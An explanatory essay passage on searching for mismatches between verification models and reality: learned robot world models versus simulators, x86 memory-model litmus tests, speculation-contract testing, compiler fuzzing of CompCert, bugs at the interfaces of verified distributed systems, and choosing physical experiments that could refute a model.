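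For each start it tries, the search runs the simulator with eight random seeds and averages the four largest prediction errors. A penalty steers it away from starts where little happens afterwards. Standard Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical surface to the errors measured so far, then tries a start where the estimated error is high or very uncertain. BasinLens does this and also varies the worst starts found so far, changing one coordinate at a time.

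In 64 runs of 64 tries each, BasinLens found an error above the threshold in 35 runs, standard Bayesian optimisation in 26 and random search in seven. BasinLens clearly beat random search, but its lead over Bayesian optimisation was not statistically significant (p = 0.061). In 18 paired runs only BasinLens succeeded, and in nine only Bayesian optimisation did. BasinLens was significantly better on two other measures, the average size of the worst error found and the success rate averaged over 16 thresholds. But with 16 or 32 tries per run, Bayesian optimisation crossed the main threshold slightly more often. On learned models of Atari games, random search or a standard method did best.

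As with the robot's speedometer, the error may come from the measurement. LeWM predicts latent states, and a separate network, called a probe, converts them into positions. On ordinary images, the probe misplaces the agent by about 20 pixels and the block by about nine. Shi and colleagues therefore describe what they found as failures of the model and probe together. In one case from the two-room task, they could largely separate the model's error from the probe's. Moving the start raised the error in the predicted position from 13 to 89 pixels, while the probe's error on real images of that episode rose only from 1.1 to 1.7 pixels.

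### Why retests stay out of the search

The worst score in a search is partly due to unlucky random seeds, so Shi and colleagues settled the list of finds before retesting them. In one experiment with a smaller set of starts, they ran 24 finds on 16 new seeds. The average error was 1.31, compared with 1.19 for the simulator's default start on the same seeds. The failures were therefore real, but milder than they had appeared during the search, when the average worst score was about 1.4 over a slightly different set of runs.

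Another retest moved one coordinate of a start the search had found by one step and again used new seeds. The average error was 1.25 around the eight worst starts, compared with 0.61 around starts with middling scores and 0.55 around random ones. This is useful to an owner because a robot in use is unlikely to begin from exactly the reported position but may well begin near it.

The retests only work if their results aren't used to choose the finds. Suppose that 64 starts all have a true error of exactly 1.0, and that each measurement is off by about 0.1 in either direction. The highest of the 64 measurements will be about 1.23. Retesting that start on new seeds will give about 1.0, and the apparent find disappears. Now suppose the tester retests the top 20 and reports whichever scores highest on the retest. That score will be about 1.19, even though no start is worse than any other, because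 the retest has become another round of the search. The same thing happens, less visibly, if the search program uses the retest scores to decide where to look next.

Testers can still use the results of a retest to start a second search, but they then need another set of unused seeds to confirm the new findings.

A confirmed prediction error may have little practical effect. Shi and colleagues compared a planner that ranked possible actions by the model's predictions with one that ranked them by the simulator's. From four starts with very high prediction errors, the planner using the simulator moved the block closer to the goal than the other planner did, by 0.44 of the block's initial distance from the goal. The difference was 0.47 from four starts with middling errors and 0.33 from four random starts. Four starts per group is thin evidence, but it gives no sign that relying on the model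 does the most harm where its errors are largest. A search meant to test a safety proof should score each case by how far the outcome falls outside what the proof allows.

### Plausible videos and wrong responses

Some learned models produce video, which makes their predictions easy to inspect and easy to trust. But a video can show a robot arm moving smoothly to a cup and lifting it even when the commands would have sent the arm somewhere else. A model used for planning has to show what the given commands would cause. *WorldSimProbe* (Co, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides this into two requirements: the robot in the video must move as commanded, and objects must respond only to what the robot does. The paper tests six models on more than 18,000 cases from three simulators.

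To test the first requirement, they gave the models commands that were valid but unusual for the scene, such as commands recorded during a different task. The more these commands differed from the movements typical of the scene, the less closely the robot in the video followed them. One would expect this if the models partly base their predictions on what robots usually do in such scenes.

The learned models also underestimated the effect of small changes to the commands. In one cube-stacking case, Co and colleagues disturbed a successful sequence more and more until it failed for good. In the simulator, this happened at a disturbance of 0.05. One model kept predicting success until the disturbance reached 0.37, and another until 1.78, more than 35 times the simulator's limit. A proof that used either model would allow far more disturbance than the simulated robot can tolerate.

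For the second requirement, they built scenes in which an object should stay where it is. In some of these, the gripper seemed about to grasp the object, but the commands didn't produce contact. The models passed only 39% of those cases. (A video in which the arm failed to move also counted as a failure.) When the object was just an extra item in the scene, the models passed 75%. In the failures where the arm did move, the object moved too, either because the arm in the video strayed and touched it or by itself.

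An AI judge that watches the videos doesn't solve the problem. When the commands were unfamiliar, a vision-language model judged that the robot had followed them in 92% of the videos, and human judges said so for 42%. Co and colleagues also tested networks that infer the commands from a video, which is the idea behind the round-trip check. Even on correct simulator videos, the networks' errors were 3.1 times as large for commands from a half-trained controller as for expert ones, and 5.6 times as large for commands from another task. A mismatch in the round-trip check may therefore come from an error in inferring the actions rather than in the prediction. The check reads sums of actions from latent states, so these figures don't apply to it directly, but the risk is greatest for the unusual plans that an intensive search produces.

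Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, looked for the point at which a robot's controller stops succeeding. They selected pairs of similar scenes in which a change, such as moving a basket, lowered the controller's success rate in the simulator. Then they ran the same controller inside seven learned models. On one set of tasks, 95% of the models' responses understated the drop. Because each pair straddles the simulator's boundary between success and failure, a model that put the boundary slightly to one side would also seem to understate the drop. That error would still matter to an owner who relied on the model to locate the boundary.

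### When the reference is another simulator

Nearly all these experiments show that a learned model disagrees with a simulator. Zhang and colleagues also used 400 runs of a physical humanoid robot as a reference, but they tested the success boundaries only in simulation. Co and colleagues list real-world measurements as future work.

Simulators also have faults. In *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026) compared 350 pairs of releases of widely used simulators. They found no changes in the physics, but also found limits on what a comparison can show. One program, Acrobot, simulates a swinging two-part arm whose energy should stay constant when no motor drives it. But the program calculates the motion in separate time steps, and with its long default step, the approximation error disturbs the energy more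 than a 30% error in a length or a mass would. A check of energy conservation against that simulator would miss such an error.

Systems that amplify tiny differences also limit these searches. Two releases of a double-pendulum simulator with identical physics started from the same state and differed by about two parts in 10¹⁶ after one step. The difference then grew tenfold every 32 steps until the two predictions were unrelated. A learned model's disagreement with a simulator after hundreds of steps therefore doesn't show that the model is wrong. For such systems, testers have to compare either short-term predictions or the range of outcomes.

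Agreement between the learned model and the simulator is harder to interpret than disagreement. A model that matches the simulator everywhere has also copied its omissions, and if the developers trained it on the simulator's output, it could not have learned anything else. In the warehouse, a simulator that doesn't model water would confirm every prediction about the loading bay, however cleverly the tester searched. The tester needs either a physical test to find the wet floor, like those engineers run on real vehicles, or separate evidence that the simulator is good enough for the purpose. Some proposals for driving simulators sort such evidence into levels.

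## Formal models tested against real processors and software

A proof about a program needs a formal model of the processor, because the program's effects depend on how the hardware carries out its instructions. Researchers can look for mistakes in that model by comparing its predictions with what real chips do. Processors are much easier to test than floors, because a few instructions run in under a microsecond and a tester can reset the memory and repeat them as often as needed.

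### A litmus test for two processors

Most computers have several processors that share one memory. These processors can produce results that would be impossible if they took turns, with every run an interleaving of their instructions. A *memory model* formally describes which results the shared memory can produce. A *litmus test* is a tiny program with a result that some memory models allow and others forbid.

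*x86-TSO*, by Sewell, Sarkar and colleagues, begins with a litmus test for Intel and AMD x86 processors. Two memory locations, x and y, both start at 0. Processor 0 writes 1 to x and then reads y, while processor 1 writes 1 to y and then reads x.

If the processors took turns, at least one of them would read 1, because whichever wrote second would then read a location that already held 1. On real x86 machines, both can read 0. Each processor behaves as if it had a *store buffer*, a private queue for writes that haven't reached the shared memory yet. Both processors can read the old values while their writes are still queued.

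Suppose two ordinary programs share a printer. Each sets its own flag to 1, checks the other's flag, and prints only if that flag is 0. A verifier that assumes turn-taking can validly prove that the programs never print at the same time, but on a real x86 machine they sometimes will.

### How the x86-CC model failed

In August 2007 Intel published eight principles about memory, in ordinary English, with ten litmus tests as examples. AMD published similar rules. Researchers turned these documents into a precise model, x86-CC. Owens, Sarkar and Sewell later reported in *A Better x86 Memory Model* that x86-CC was unsound with respect to real hardware.

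Paul Loewenstein supplied the counterexample in November 2008. In his test, known as n6, both locations again start at 0. Processor 0 writes 1 to x, then reads x and then y. Processor 1 writes 2 to y and then 2 to x. On an Intel Core 2 Duo, processor 0 can read 1 from x and 0 from y in a run that ends with x holding 1.

The x86-CC model rules out this outcome, but store buffers make it possible. Processor 0 puts its write of 1 to x in its buffer, reads the 1 back from there, and reads the old value of y, 0, from memory. Processor 1 then sends its writes to y and x to memory, and processor 0's delayed 1 arrives afterwards and replaces the 2 in x. The argument for ruling this out is that processor 0 read y before processor 1 wrote to it, and processor 1 wrote to x later still, so x should end up holding 2. That assumes processor 0's write to x had already reached memory when it read y.

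A single test from an outsider, Loewenstein, refuted the model. He had worked on a memory model for SPARC, a different processor family that behaves as if it had store buffers, so he was well placed to think of this case.

Sewell and colleagues replaced x86-CC with x86-TSO, which describes an abstract machine. Each thread has its own store buffer, and writes leave the buffer in the order they entered. When a thread reads a location, it gets its own latest buffered write to that location, or the value in shared memory if it has no such write. Some instructions lock the memory or wait for the buffer to empty. The model's stated scope covers typical programs and most operating system code, but excludes cases such as self-modifying code.

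The table compares the models on three tests. Some of the entries for Intel's documents are Sewell and colleagues' readings of ambiguous prose.

| Result | Intel 2007 and x86-CC | Intel manual from November 2008 | x86-TSO | Real processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two processors see two other processors' writes in opposite orders | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not seen |
| The n6 result | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Seen |
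| Two processors write to one location, and each then reads the other's value | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden | Not seen |

Intel's 2008 revision seems to have fixed the unsoundness, but it also allowed a strange result that x86-CC had correctly excluded. Allowing extra results is safe for a proof, but it gives programmers fewer guarantees. The x86-TSO model matches all three rows, but this is only weak evidence in its favour because it was designed to fit them.

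Programmers can also use a precise model to settle disagreements. In 1999, Linux programmers exchanged 119 messages about whether they could safely speed up the code that releases a lock, and apparently needed Intel staff to resolve the question. A few lines of reasoning with x86-TSO show that they could. Writes leave the buffer in order, so everything a thread wrote while it held the lock reaches memory before the write that releases it.

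### Generating tests and running them

People can think of only so many litmus tests, so researchers also generate them automatically. Sewell and colleagues mention Sun's TSOtool, which runs pseudo-random programs and checks the results against a memory model. They also mention a similar random generator at Intel.

A generator can also work backwards from a target result. In the printer example, the write to x comes before the read of y. That read returned 0, so it came before the write to y, which came before the read of x. That read also returned 0, so it came before the write to x, which completes a loop that no order of turns can satisfy. A program can list every such loop up to a certain length and write a litmus test for each one. This covers the short tests systematically, while random generation can reach longer tests but only by chance.

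Sewell and colleagues checked x86-TSO with a tool called litmus, which runs each test many times and varies how it uses memory to provoke every possible result. Another program calculated all the results that x86-TSO allows. The observed and allowed results matched exactly in every reported test. The researchers also checked their description of individual instructions on 4,600 random examples and found no mismatch.

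Some results that a model allows are extremely rare on real machines. x86-TSO allows one result in a variant of the printer test that appeared in only 4 of 3.2 billion runs, and on only one kind of machine. At that rate, a tester who made 100 million runs would have about a 12% chance of seeing it. On the other machines, it might never appear, however long the test ran. If a model had wrongly forbidden that result, most searches would have missed the error.

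Testing can't refute every claim in a model. For example, the x86-TSO model assumes that each write eventually reaches the shared memory. No finite run can contradict this, because the write might still arrive later. Sewell and colleagues call the assumption tentative, and for AMD processors they rely on an assurance that it holds.

### When the chip is wrong

A result that the model forbids can also mean that the chip is faulty. Alglave, Maranget and Tautschnig (2013), in *Herding Cats*, proposed a model for ARM processors, and their tests revealed a behaviour that ARM later acknowledged as a bug. Further testing found 31 more anomalies. For IBM's Power processors, they instead found a flaw in a model by comparing an earlier formal description with their own, so working out where two models of the same chip differ can also expose an error.

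ARM can declare its own chip wrong because a processor's specification is partly a promise about how the chip should behave. But that doesn't make a proof about a program running on the faulty chip valid. Until someone replaces the chip or works around the bug, the chip's owner has to treat the mismatch as a failure of the verification model.

Engineers who have a chip's design can look for such faults before anyone makes the chip. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025) compared a processor design with a formal specification of its instructions and found around 30 bugs, some of them exploitable. Nearly all concerned security features that engineers had added to an existing design. According to the paper, intensive simulation would probably have found some of the bugs, but many of the more interesting ones appear only when several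 instructions interact.

*Herding Cats* also introduces mole, a tool that searches programs for patterns that depend on weak memory, and applies it to the C and C++ code of a Debian Linux distribution. This search helps identify which mismatches matter, because an error in the memory model is more urgent if thousands of programs contain the pattern that triggers it than if only a litmus test does.

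### Testing what a processor reveals

Modern processors predict which instructions will come next and start running them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces may remain, for example in the cache, the small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Someone who measures those traces may learn information the program should have kept private.

A *speculation contract* formally specifies, for each program and input, what information a processor may reveal to an observer in this way. A programmer can try to prove that this information never includes a secret. As with the warehouse robot, the proof is worth little if the real processor reveals more than the contract allows.

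A single run can't show a violation, because the contract makes a prediction about pairs of runs. If the allowed information is the same for two inputs, the traces should be the same too. *Revizor* (2021) presents a tool that uses this idea to test processors without access to their designs:

1. Generate a short random program and many inputs for it.
2. Run them on a simulator of the contract, and group the inputs for which the allowed information is identical.
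3. Run the same program and inputs on the real processor, and record the traces.
4. Report a violation if two inputs in the same group leave different traces.

The method can't detect violations if every input is in its own group, because the tester has no pairs to compare. The tester also has to repeat the measurements, because other activity on the chip can disturb the traces. The *Revizor* experiments on Intel processors found violations that corresponded to known vulnerabilities and new variants, and the paper reports no false positives.

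The tool tested the processors against many different contracts. This is useful because a processor with a known leak will violate a strict contract repeatedly, which can hide other problems. If the tester switches to a looser contract that permits the known leak, any remaining violation must have a different cause. But a programmer who relies on the looser contract must also prove that her program stays safe when the processor leaks in the permitted way.

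Engineers with access to a processor's design can prove that it satisfies a contract. *Granite* (2026) describes a method for such proofs, which removes the need to trust the processor design. If engineers combine the proof with one about the software, users don't have to trust the contract either, which is about 700 lines long. According to the paper, they must still trust the models of the memory system and the external world, the program that checks the proof, and the program that converts the design into a standard hardware language.

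### Six CPU-years against CompCert

A compiler translates a program from a language such as C into instructions for a processor. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its translation preserves the program's meaning. The proof relies on a formal model of C and another of the processor's instructions.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested C compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. The tester compiles each program with several compilers and runs the results. Each run prints a number calculated from the program's final data. If the numbers differ, at least one compiler is wrong, so the tester can find bugs without knowing the right answer in advance.

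Most of the work in Csmith goes into avoiding test programs that could behave differently under two correct compilers. Such differences can arise from the 191 kinds of operation that the C standard leaves undefined, such as letting certain calculations overflow, and the 52 cases where it lets a compiler choose between options. Csmith analyses each program as it writes it and discards any part that would depend on one of these.

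Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to 11 compiler teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. CompCert had a few crashes, and it also had six mistranslations in its front end, the part that first processes the C code. The proof didn't cover that part, and the main developer responded partly by extending the proof to more of it.

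Two other bugs came from a mistake in the verification model. CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, but that field of a PowerPC instruction has only 16 bits and can't hold anything below −32,768. The formal model of the processor had left out this limit. The next program in the chain rejected the instruction, so the error did no harm.

By early 2011, Csmith could find no mistranslations in the version of CompCert then under development, after searching for the equivalent of about six years on one processor. The same tool had found mistranslations in each of the commercial compilers within a few hours. Those real errors give a rough measure of Csmith's ability to detect mistranslations, much as planted errors would. The result is most impressive for the middle part of the compiler, where the other compilers had many bugs. Csmith never found one there in CompCert,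 so the clean result there can't be due to repairs that Csmith had prompted.

Such repairs probably did produce a clean result for LLVM, an unverified compiler. In July 2019 John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, ran a million tests overnight and found no crashes or mistranslations, after LLVM's developers had spent years fixing the bugs that Csmith could trigger. The version of Csmith that tested CompCert also could not find errors that depend on floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, because it generated no programs that used them.

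Yang and colleagues also examined *coverage*, the share of a program's code that tests run, which is often used as a substitute for detection power. Adding Csmith's programs to the existing tests for two large compilers, GCC and LLVM, barely increased coverage, yet Csmith found bugs that those tests had missed. Similarly, tests can run every line of a model and still miss errors that appear only when lines run in particular combinations.

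Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result from a Csmith program, which should encourage people who want to compare independently built models. They contrast this with the shared failures that Knight and Leveson found. They suggest the reason is that compilers use very different internal representations of a program, and most bugs arise while the compiler is working on those. However, their method would have missed any error that all the compilers shared.

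### Where verified distributed systems failed

In a distributed system, several computers keep copies of the same data that must stay consistent even when machines crash or messages go missing, which is hard to get right. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. They read the code, compared the systems with one another, and ran them on deliberately unreliable networks and disks.

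They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in or around the *shim layer*, the code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. In more than eight months of looking, they found none in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. By contrast, established systems without proofs have had many protocol bugs.

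In several cases, the developers had assumed something about the environment that wasn't true:

| System | Assumption | What happened | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdi | A single read from the network returns the whole request | The read returned part of it | The server crashed |
| Chapar | The network never duplicates a message | An old update arrived twice | It could overwrite a newer one |
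| Verdi | A file that won't open doesn't exist | A temporary error blocked the file | The server restarted as if its earlier work had never happened |
| Verdi | The program never runs out of stack memory | One computer fell over 500,000 requests behind | The server crashed |

The last bug was in code that a tool had generated from the verified part. The theorem was still valid, but it did not cover memory. The mopped floor example is the same kind of failure, because that model also left out a variable.

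One of the specification bugs was in IronFleet. Users generally expect a system like IronFleet to carry out each request exactly once, even if the network delivers it twice, and IronFleet did so. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines of code, and the altered system still passed verification because the specification had never required the feature. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the gap and that their definition of correctness didn't include the feature. Breaking a system on purpose is an easy way to find out what its specification leaves out, because if the proof still holds, it didn't depend on the broken part.

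Fonseca and colleagues then built PK, a testing toolkit that concentrates on the interfaces between verified code and everything else. PK duplicates messages, interrupts disk writes and produces false error reports, all of which a real operating system or network is allowed to do but seldom does. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs, but they built it after studying those bugs, so this rate probably overstates how well it would find new ones.

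The sample is also small, and Fonseca and colleagues warn against generalising from it. But *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on language models and software vulnerabilities, likewise concludes that verified systems have failed mostly at their unverified interfaces. IronFleet had the fewest unverified parts of the three systems and no shim-layer bugs.

### AI searches of verified software

By 2026, AI systems were both writing verified software and attacking it. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a file compression program, and proved it correct in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. (On its own, this theorem would also be true of two programs that return their input unchanged. The project proved other properties as well.)

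*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a weekend in April 2026 when a Claude agent tested the program. The theorems and documentation were removed first, out of concern that the agent would give up early if it knew the program came with proofs. The agent set up 16 *fuzzers*, programs that feed large numbers of altered inputs to software and check for failures. In about 19 hours, the fuzzers ran the program nearly 106 million times.

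The search found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs. It also found a way to crash the unverified part of lean-zip that reads archive files. As with CompCert and the distributed systems, the bugs were outside the verified code, but this search took one person a weekend rather than eight months. It was also narrower. The tools mostly watched for crashes and misuse of memory, so they would have missed many cases of wrong output, and Lean itself prevents most memory errors even in code without proofs.

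The proof checker can be wrong too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking a bogus proof of the theorem as checked. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Testing a guarantee therefore has to include trying to get false theorems past the checker, as well as trying to contradict the model.

People also disagree about what counts as a fault. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, argues that formally verified cryptographic libraries give false assurance. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) claims that six projects contain sixteen vulnerabilities, and attributes them to unverified wrappers, wrong specifications, false proofs and unsound axioms. Two months earlier, Cryspen, which makes such libraries, had replied that nobody had found any bugs in the verified code, according to Symbolic Software's *We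 Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026). Cryspen's reply, *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, describes another project, HACL*, with 245,000 lines of verified source code and several bugs in nine years of use.

Part of this dispute is about what counts as a bug. Code that does exactly what a wrong specification requires has no bug in the narrow sense, but that doesn't make its users safer. The claims about false proofs and unsound axioms are more serious, because a theorem that depends on either may not hold even within its own model. Developers can avoid the dispute over definitions by stating in advance which failures would count against the guarantee, including failures in unverified parts.

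AI systems can also write the formal models. In *Specula* (2026), AI agents wrote models of 48 existing systems. A *model checker* then explored the states each model could reach, looking for violations of the stated requirements. The paper reports 249 bugs, 207 of them new. Developers had been told of 89 and had confirmed 68 when the paper was written.

A violation in the model may come from a mistake in the model, so confirmation by the developers is stronger evidence than the total of 249. If an agent leaves out some of the real system's behaviour, the model checker can't find bugs that depend on it. Still, if agents can write models this cheaply, a system's owner could ask several of them to model it and test the points where the models disagree.

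### What models of societies and ecosystems lack

These searches worked partly because the tests were quick. A litmus test can run billions of times, and Yang and colleagues ran a million programs through many versions of two compilers in a week and a half on 20 machines. If a model predicts how a fish population will respond to a fishing quota, and each test takes a year, the 3,000 clean tests needed to support an error rate below 0.1% would take 3,000 years in one lake. Testing many lakes at once would be faster, but they share the same weather and diseases, so the results wouldn't be independent.

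The tests were also repeatable. Anyone with the right kind of chip can reset x and y to 0 and try n6 again, and two chips of the same type are nearly identical. Experiments on lakes or people are harder to repeat. A lake that has lost its largest fish doesn't return to its starting state, and no other lake is an exact copy of it. People remember earlier tests and may behave differently as a result. If a town reacts unexpectedly to a new tax, a second trial there tests how people respond to a tax they have already experienced.

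A precise model was just as important. x86-TSO specifies every result that a litmus test may produce, so one confirmed result outside that set refutes it. Intel's prose principles were much harder to test, because readers couldn't agree on what "causality" meant in them. Models of societies often have the same problem with terms such as "trust" or "stability". They also tend to predict averages, which a single outcome rarely contradicts.

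Of these three advantages, modellers can do the most to supply precision. Before anyone collects data, they can define how to measure each quantity and state the range of outcomes the model allows. Even a wide range, which may be all they can defend, makes a clear refutation possible.

The lesson about interfaces is harder to apply to AI systems. In the distributed systems, most of the bugs appeared in parts that were typically only a few hundred lines long, so testers could examine all of them. If an AI system acts on a city or a fishery, its world model corresponds to the shim layer, and it has to describe people, markets, weather and much else that nobody has written down as code. A company also can't resolve a mismatch between the model and the city by correcting the city, as it could with a faulty product. Testers can still run billions of tests on the parts of the model that describe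 computers. For the rest, they may get only a handful of experiments, so they have to choose the ones most likely to prove the model wrong.

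## Physical experiments chosen to contradict a model

The owner of the warehouse robot might be able to run only ten braking tests before the site opens, and the manager of a fishery might have only one season for testing.

### Experiments on which rival models disagree

One approach is to build several models that fit the existing data, then run the experiment where their predictions differ most. If two predictions differ by more than twice the tolerance, the result must contradict at least one of the models.

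Suppose the robot weighs 100 kg and carried no load in any of its recorded stops. In one model, the grip of the tyres limits the braking, so the robot stops in 1.15 m whatever it carries. In a rival model, the brakes supply a fixed force, so the stopping distance grows in proportion to the total weight. Both models fit the records. With a 1 kg load, their predictions differ by about 1 cm, which the tester might not be able to measure. With a 100 kg load, they differ by 1.15 m, so a single stop is enough to refute one of them.

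Bongard and Lipson (2005), in *Nonlinear System Identification Using Coevolution of Models and Tests*, automated this choice. Their method repeats three steps:

1. Search for models that reproduce every result so far.
2. Search for a test on which the best of these models disagree.
3. Run that test on the real system and add the result to the data.

If half of the remaining models predict one result of an experiment and half predict another, running the experiment eliminates about half of them. Twenty such experiments could narrow a million models down to one.

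In one trial, the hidden system was a simple machine that accepts or rejects strings of ten 0s and 1s, and the method had to work out the machine's rules from its outputs. It tested only strings that its two best models classified differently. After about 200 tests, it could find a model that was right about all 1,024 possible strings. On most of the 30 machines in the study, it needed significantly fewer tests than a version that picked strings at random. On machines that gave the same output for almost every string, the chosen strings produced the rarer output more often than random ones did. This is encouraging for evaluators, who are also looking for rare outcomes.

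*Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) applied the idea to a physical robot that had to adapt after damage. According to The Future of Things' *Self Modeling Robot*, the robot began with random movements, recorded two tilt angles, and formed competing models of its own body. It then performed the movement for which the models' predictions differed most. Bongard told Scientific American that a planetary rover couldn't learn from hundreds of thousands of trials, because it might damage itself further or fall off a cliff.

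The method can't find an error that all the models share. Neither braking model includes water, so searching for disagreement between them gives no reason to test on a wet floor. Adding models helps only if some of them treat water differently. In a warehouse, nobody can guarantee that the candidates include a correct model. The trial with the hidden machines avoided this problem because Bongard and Lipson gave the method the number of states in each machine, so a correct model was always among the candidates.

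Bongard and Lipson mention two signs of trouble. If no model fits all the results, the real system may lie outside the set of models under consideration. If no test makes the models disagree, the available tests may be unable to reveal some aspect of the system. An owner could easily mistake this agreement for success. When the models have become too similar, Bongard and Lipson suggest looking for tests whose results would differ from earlier ones. The robot's owner could likewise reserve three of her ten tests for conditions that nobody has tried, whatever the models predict.

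An evaluator also has to depart from the method when every model fails to predict a test's result. *Co-evolutionary Variance Can Guide Physical Testing in Evolutionary System Identification* (Zykov, Bongard and Lipson, 2005) reports that such tests stall the search, because they don't separate better models from worse ones. One remedy is to set the hard tests aside until the models improve. This is reasonable for someone who wants to learn a model, but an evaluator should report the result immediately, because it contradicts every model she has.

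### From a simulator to a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, used a simulator to choose physical experiments. They recreated a Californian test site in the simulator and ran a self-driving car's software through one scenario, in which the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates, and walks on. Three numbers varied: when the pedestrian set off, how far she walked before hesitating, and how long she hesitated. A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 m of the centre of the pedestrian. (The front bumper is 2.1 m from the car's centre.)

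Only 2% of the 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe, so seven cases picked at random would have had an 87% chance of all being safe. Fremont and colleagues instead picked two unsafe cases (F1 and F2), three safe cases close to unsafe ones (M1 to M3), and two safe cases with only safe neighbours (S1 and S2). They ran each case several times on the track with a real car and a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform.

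| Case | Closest approach in simulator | Track runs | Closest approach on track | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 m | 4 | 2.06 to 6.19 m | 2 |
| F2 | 1.91 m | 4 | 1.58 to 3.24 m | 3 |
| M1 | 4.05 m | 2 | 7.20 to 7.89 m | 0 |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 5 | 3.40 to 14.38 m | 0 |
| M3 | 5.85 m | 3 | 1.94 to 6.36 m | 1 |
| S1 | 5.45 m | 3 | 2.79 to 8.50 m | 0 |
| S2 | 5.95 m | 2 | 6.36 to 9.00 m | 0 |

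The simulator predicted that eight of the runs would be unsafe, and five were (62.5%), including one in which the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs it predicted would be safe, 14 were (93.3%). These percentages are very uncertain. If the runs were independent, the 95% intervals would be 24% to 91% and 68% to almost 100%, but several runs repeat the same case, so the true uncertainty is larger.

The three runs that were safer than predicted would not undermine a safety proof. The unsafe run of M3 would, because the simulator predicted a closest approach of 5.85 m and the car came within 1.94 m. One run of S1, which Fremont and colleagues had chosen as a clearly safe case, came within 29 cm of the limit. M3's simulated distance was larger than S1's, so it gave no warning of the unsafe run. The only warning was that M3 had unsafe neighbours.

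As with the robot's speedometer, the fault may lie in the test rather than the model. For example, somebody had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. To reduce this uncertainty, Fremont and colleagues took the actual timings from four track runs and simulated each run five more times. They measured the worst mismatch between trajectories at any point, counting a metre and a second as equal. The real and simulated trajectories still differed by 5 to 11 on average, while repeated simulations of the same run differed by 1 to 4. If engineers could put a firm upper limit on this measure, a guarantee proved in the simulator with enough margin would also hold for the real car. Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulator was not yet accurate enough for that.

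Track testing also takes a lot of time and people. About eight people spent half a day setting up the scenario and another half a day on around 25 runs. At that rate, the 3,000 clean runs needed to support an error rate below 0.1% would take the same team 120 half-days, not counting further setup. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) describes exhaustive real-world testing as "costly, impractical, and dangerous", and developers still do most of their testing in simulation for these reasons.

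The figures from 2020 describe one junction, one pedestrian and a version of the driving software from January 2019, so they don't show how often a failure in a current simulator would recur on a track. The procedure still applies, especially the decision to run cases that the simulator had marked as safe. If Fremont and colleagues had run only the two unsafe cases on the track, they could have confirmed that the simulator finds real failures, but they would not have discovered that it also misses some.

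### Records of other people's decisions

An owner may not need a new experiment if other people have already taken the relevant actions and recorded the results. Hospitals, for example, keep detailed records of treatments and patient outcomes. In *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023) consider how such records can be used to assess a *digital twin*, a simulation that predicts how a real process will respond to different actions. They conclude that the records alone can sometimes refute these predictions but cannot certify them.

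Records of past operation can fail to expose a model's error because the people who chose the actions may have known something they didn't record. Suppose human drivers operated the warehouse robot for a year, braking hard on 80% of approaches and gently on the rest. The hard stops averaged 1.1 m, as the model predicts. But the drivers braked gently wherever the floor looked wet, and nobody wrote down which floors were wet. If they had braked hard there too, the robot might have needed 2.3 m to stop, or only 1.1 m. The records would be the same in either case, however many years they covered.

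Statisticians call an unrecorded influence on both the choice of action and the result an *unmeasured confounder*. A randomised experiment prevents it from affecting the choice. If a coin toss had decided when to brake hard, wet floors would have been about as common among the hard stops as among the gentle ones, and the average result of the hard stops would have been a fair estimate for all approaches.

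Without randomisation, the owner can still calculate limits. Cornish and colleagues build on a result that the econometrician Charles Manski published in 1990. Let π be the share of cases in which somebody took the action, and let m be the average outcome in those cases. Suppose also that every outcome must lie between L and U. The average outcome if somebody took the action in *every* case is then at least

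πm + (1 − π)L

and at most

πm + (1 − π)U.

The first term comes from the records. The second covers cases where nobody took the action, using first the lowest possible outcome and then the highest.

For the robot, π is 0.8 and m is 1.1 m. If every stop takes between 0.5 and 2.5 m, the average stopping distance with hard braking on all approaches lies between 0.98 and 1.38 m. A model that predicts an average of 0.9 m is therefore wrong, whatever the drivers knew about the floors. A model that predicts 1.1 m is within the range but could still be wrong, because the true average would be 1.34 m if hard stops on the wet floors took 2.3 m.

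The gap between the limits is (1 − π)(U − L), so it is narrow for actions that people usually took and wide for those they seldom took. It also tends to be wide for sequences of treatments, because few patients receive any particular sequence. Cornish and colleagues wanted to narrow it by looking at smaller groups, such as patients whose blood pressure had fallen by the second hour of a given treatment. Manski's result can't be used for this, because nobody knows how the blood pressure of patients on other treatments would have responded to this one. The new method therefore uses each patient's record only up to the point where the treatment departed from the sequence under test. Cornish and colleagues prove that these limits are valid and are the tightest possible without further assumptions.

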